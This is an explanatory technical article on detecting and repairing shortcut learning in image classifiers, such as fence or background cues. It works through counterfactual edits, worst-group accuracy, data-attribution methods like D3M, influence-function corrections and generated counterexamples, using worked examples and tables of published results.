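One way to test for a fence shortcut is to paste a fence in front of 200 test cows that have none and that the model classifies correctly, then run the model again. Each cow is its own control, so differences in pose and lighting cancel out. A model can make mistakes because an edited picture looks unnatural, so the same cows need a second edit of similar size, such as a hedge. If the model labels 110 cows "sheep" with the fence and 10 with the hedge, the fence itself accounts for about 100 changes, or half of the cows.

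The reverse edit, painting out the fence, measures how many existing errors the fence explains. Of the 40 test cows that the model classified as sheep, 28 stood behind a fence. If painting out the fence corrects 21 of these, those 21 errors depended on the fence, and the other 19 of the 40 errors need another explanation.

These edits can only test a feature that someone already suspects. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method that needs no prior suspicion, in which a generative model changes an image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. They trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. To change the classifier's answer for one face from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generative model made the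 watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. The edited image still has to look like a photograph, because barely visible noise can also change a classifier's answer without revealing which features the classifier uses.

### Accuracy for each class and background

The second test needs no editing, only test images with known backgrounds. Suppose a bird classifier gets these results:

| Bird | Background | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
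|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird | Water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird | Water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Waterbird | Land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | | 1,000 | 938 | 93.8% |

The 93.8% average hides most of the problem because 900 of the birds are on their usual background, so a classifier that used only the background would get 90%. Accuracy by class, 97% for landbirds and 84% for waterbirds, also hides most of it. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the class-and-background combination where the model does worst, is 40%. That group has only 50 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 54%.

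Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models*, Dai and Joshi report hair-colour classification accuracy on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, of 99.9% for men who were not blond and 37.0% for blond men. Blond men make up only 1% of the training images, so overall accuracy is still about 96% if the groups are weighted by their share of the training set.

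The model must not have trained on the images used for this test. Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In 98% of the training images, the colour matched the diagnosis. The network got every training image right, including the eight in each minority group, because it had memorised these exceptions. Its validation accuracy was 99.0%, but on a test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

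Low accuracy in one group doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut. For example, waterbirds on land might be harder to recognise because grass hides their feet. Editing an image to move the same bird from water to land distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Retraining without the suspected images

The third test checks whether the suspected training images taught the model the shortcut:

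1. Train on the full dataset with several seeds.
2. Remove the suspected images, such as all the sheep behind fences, and retrain with the same seeds.
3. Put them back, remove the same number of random images of the same class, and retrain again.
4. Compare the three sets of models on worst-group accuracy and on the pasted-fence test.

The random control matters because deleting images has side effects. With 300 of 1,000 sheep gone, a model is less likely to predict "sheep" for any picture, and that alone would correct some of the cows it had mislabelled as sheep. Shrinking the dataset can also make the shortcut problem worse. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) kept random subsets of Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most birds appear on their usual background, and found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened as the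 subsets got smaller.

A high influence score doesn't guarantee that a set of images will beat the control. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that in language models, reweighting training examples chosen by influence functions often works little better than reweighting random ones.

Painting over the fences instead of deleting the images keeps the sheep in the training set. The control is then to paint over an equally large area elsewhere in each picture.

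### Data Debiasing with Datamodels

*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution scores to choose which images to delete. Its method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), needs group labels for a validation set but not for the much larger training set.

1. Use TRAK to estimate the effect of each training image on each validation image. The effect is the change in $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Jain and colleagues average over 100 trained models.
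2. Average these effects within each group. Call the result $\tau_{g,i}$ for training image $i$ and group $g$.
3. Combine the group effects into one score, giving more weight to groups with a high average loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}}.$$

4. Delete every training image with a negative score and retrain.

Jain and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ without tuning it. With $\beta$ at zero, all groups would count equally, and with a very large $\beta$ only the worst group would count.

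The table works through invented numbers for two training images in the bird example.

| Validation group | Loss | Weight | Effect of a landbird on land | Effect of a landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Landbird on water | 0.70 | 0.23 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.50 | 0.51 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
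| Combined score | | | −0.25 | +0.04 |

D3M would keep the landbird on water and delete the landbird on land, because that image most hurts the model's performance on its weakest group.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and two tasks from CelebA. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies people as young or old, and young women and old men outnumber the other two groups by four to one. In CelebA-Blond, 94% of the blond people are women. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of the method and several alternatives. Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and refits only the final layer on a balanced set of images.

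| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Balancing by deletion | Both sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 |
| Balancing by resampling | Both sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 |
| Group DRO | Both sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 |
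| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

D3M raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points over ordinary training and beat balancing by deletion on all three datasets. Its advantage over the best alternative is small or absent, and the published figures have no error bars. On CelebA-Age, it tied with balancing by resampling, which draws training batches with equal numbers from each group and keeps the dataset the same size. D3M's main advantage is that it doesn't require a group label for every training image.

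Jain and colleagues report how many images they removed for only one dataset, CelebA-Age. Balancing its 40,000 majority images against its 10,000 minority images means deleting 30,000. D3M needed to delete about 10,000, which is still a fifth of the dataset, and it clearly beat deleting random images. Elsewhere the paper reports that D3M deletes 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, which would mean 12,500 deletions. The two figures may differ because deleting every image with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number.

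The images with the worst scores were atypical members of the majority groups. Many showed young people with grey hair, or old people with stubble or bushy eyebrows. Deleting every image in the five worst subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Jain and colleagues also found many labelling errors in these subgroups. Their example is platinum-blond hair recorded as grey, which is an error in the hair attribute and not necessarily in the age label. If many of the age labels were wrong too, part of the improvement came from removing mislabelled images, and relabelling them would have been better than deleting them. An improvement after deletion is therefore not enough to confirm a shortcut.

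### Finding the groups from the scores

Auto-D3M, the version of D3M that doesn't use group labels, assumes that a model relies on different training images for different groups. For each class, it represents every validation image as a vector of attribution scores, one per training image, and finds the direction in which these vectors vary most. It then splits the class's validation images in two along that direction and treats the two parts as groups.

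Jain and colleagues used it on seven ImageNet classes where nobody had planted a shortcut. It separated photographs of tench with a person in them from those without, and cooked cauliflowers from raw ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of the classes. The results in the D3M column relied on validation images that people had assigned to groups.

| Class | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
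|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Tench | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 |
| Cauliflower | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Strawberry | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 |

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points in every case. Retraining changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, which is better evidence that attribution can expose a natural shortcut than the wolf and beekeeper maps are. But each class has only 50 test images, so a group may contain only a few, and other methods had already found matching patterns.

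The direction of greatest variation also may not be the shortcut. On a text dataset, Jain and colleagues had to look through several directions and choose one. A person still has to look at the two groups and decide whether the difference between them is a fault.

### When the shortcut distorts the scores

*An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution*, by Shubham, Sastry and Ap (2026), reports that spurious features can influence attribution scores based on the neural tangent kernel. Like TRAK, this method treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. If a model mostly represents the background, images with matching backgrounds have similar gradients, so the scores partly measure background similarity.

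*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly argues that the scores researchers commonly use to choose smaller training sets depend largely on spurious features, and so are a poor measure of an image's importance.

Shubham and colleagues add a second source of information, a description of the bias in words:

1. Label a small validation set using existing metadata, or have a model that handles both images and text do it.
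2. Extract a short description of the bias, such as "a bird on land".
3. Find the training images that match the description, and use their attribution scores to choose which to delete.
4. Retrain on the rest.

An earlier workshop version, *Text‑Guided Data Attribution*, states the rule in step 3 more plainly, saying to delete images that both match the description and have a very harmful score. Suppose a mislabelled waterbird on water has a harm score of 0.9, and a correctly labelled landbird on land has a harm score of 0.3. Ranking by harm alone would delete the mislabelled bird first. The description excludes that bird because its background is water, and leaves the landbird as a candidate for deletion.

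Shubham and colleagues report better average and worst-group accuracy than earlier attribution-based methods. But their approach depends on a correct description of the shortcut. It should work better for a fence or a watermark than for a slight colour cast from one hospital's scanner, which is hard to describe and which a general image-and-text model may not recognise.

### Why single scores do not add up

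D3M assumes that the effect of deleting many images is the sum of their separate effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption on linear classifiers for five datasets, including MNIST and photographs of dogs and fish. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most were groups of similar examples. The summed influence scores ranked the groups in nearly the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but they usually underestimated the size of the effects.

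Redundancy is one reason. Removing some of the fenced sheep also removes some of the curvature that held the model in place, which a sum of influence scores ignores. Suppose the fenced sheep supply a share $\rho$ of the curvature in the direction that links fences to sheep. With a correction for this, known as the one-step Newton approximation, removing a fraction $q$ of the fenced sheep shifts the parameters in proportion to

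$$\frac{q}{1-q\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, removing all the fenced sheep gives a shift of 5, and removing half gives 0.83. The summed scores predict shifts of 1 and 0.5, respectively. Removing half therefore produces only a sixth of the full effect, so someone who tries that first might wrongly conclude that the fenced sheep don't matter.

Simple counts also support this. Suppose 300 of 1,000 training sheep and 30 of 1,000 training cows are behind fences, so 91% of the fenced animals are sheep. Deleting 150 fenced sheep only lowers that share to 83%. Lowering it to 50% requires deleting 270.

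Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the estimate, the way the test loss responds to the shift in parameters. They add a term for every pair of images in the group $S$:

$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\kappa_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is the ordinary influence score and $n$ is the size of the training set. For a simple two-class model, $\kappa_{ij}$ is the product of the two images' residuals and a measure of how similar the images are. Two similar images with the same label have a positive $\kappa_{ij}$. If both are harmful, their $s_i$ are negative, so the extra term shrinks the predicted benefit of deleting both. On six combinations of dataset and model, up to a small ResNet, the corrected estimate matched retraining substantially better than the plain sum.

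For harmful groups, the two corrections have opposite effects. The loss of curvature makes the parameters move further than the sum predicts, but the test loss falls more and more slowly as they move. This probably explains why Koh and colleagues found an exception for groups whose removal lowers the test loss, where the sum did not consistently underestimate the effect. Those are the groups that somebody repairing a dataset wants to delete, so the sum gives neither a reliable estimate of the benefit nor a lower limit on it.

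Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, recommend scoring whole groups from the start. Their reference measure is the change in any chosen property of the model, such as its loss on cows behind fences, when it is retrained without one group. With 50 groups, this takes 51 sets of training runs, however many images there are. They also adapt the faster methods to groups, which speeds them up by as much as 10 to 50 times. But for influence functions, the group score is still the sum of the single-image scores, so it has the same error. Retraining without the whole group avoids this error, but someone has to define the group first.

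### Counterexamples, reweighting and retraining the last layer

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs that don't use attribution, under deliberately difficult conditions. Four of their five datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each came in two versions. The shortcut matched the class in 98% of cases in one version but only about 74% in the other, because one of the two classes was split evenly, for example between light and dark backgrounds. The fifth dataset, Follicles, contained microscope images in which size was a natural shortcut, since more mature follicles are usually larger.

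One repair is to train the classifier on counterexamples. A generative model edits each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a "teacher" then checks whether the true class has changed. If the edit adds a fence but the animal is still a cow, the edited image joins the training set with the label "cow". Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that this method needs no group labels and adds new images to the rare groups, whereas reweighting only uses the existing ones more often.

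The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first four datasets are the versions in which the shortcut matches both classes equally strongly.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Before repair | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces | Watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
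| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Tissue images | Hospital colour | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Generated counterexamples gave the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine dataset versions in the study. But on the other version of the tissue images, they lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

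The comparison favours counterexamples in two ways. Delzer and Bender helped develop the method, and they used a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut, which someone with a faulty dataset wouldn't have. A person could act as the teacher instead, but would have to check 4,000 pictures if each of 1,000 images had four edited versions.

Last-layer retraining, however, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender used 32 training images, eight from each group, to give every method the same data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On Follicles, with 372 images, last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy, although the whole test set had only about 150 images. It also did best on Waterbirds in the comparison by Jain and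 colleagues, where it could use the validation images. If a few hundred images whose groups are known are available, it is a fast and simple repair to try first.

Most of these methods, including D3M, need group labels, which can be hard to obtain. When Delzer and Bender tried to get them automatically by clustering pixel maps, they found no usable groups for the blond-hair data. For the smiling faces, their clustering put 30 images in one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. Each rare group also had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing between models. Groups get even smaller when there are several shortcuts, since two classes and three yes-or-no shortcuts give 16 groups.

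The study did not include D3M, so its results don't show whether deleting images would work with so little data. With eight images in a rare group, deleting images to balance the groups would leave 32 of the 800 training images.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining also repair only the model. The fault remains in the dataset, so the next model trained on it may learn the same shortcut. Deleting, editing or adding images changes the dataset. In the fence example, adding 270 photographs of cows behind fences would make fenced cows as common as fenced sheep. Deleting 270 photographs of fenced sheep would do the same, but would lose correctly labelled images.
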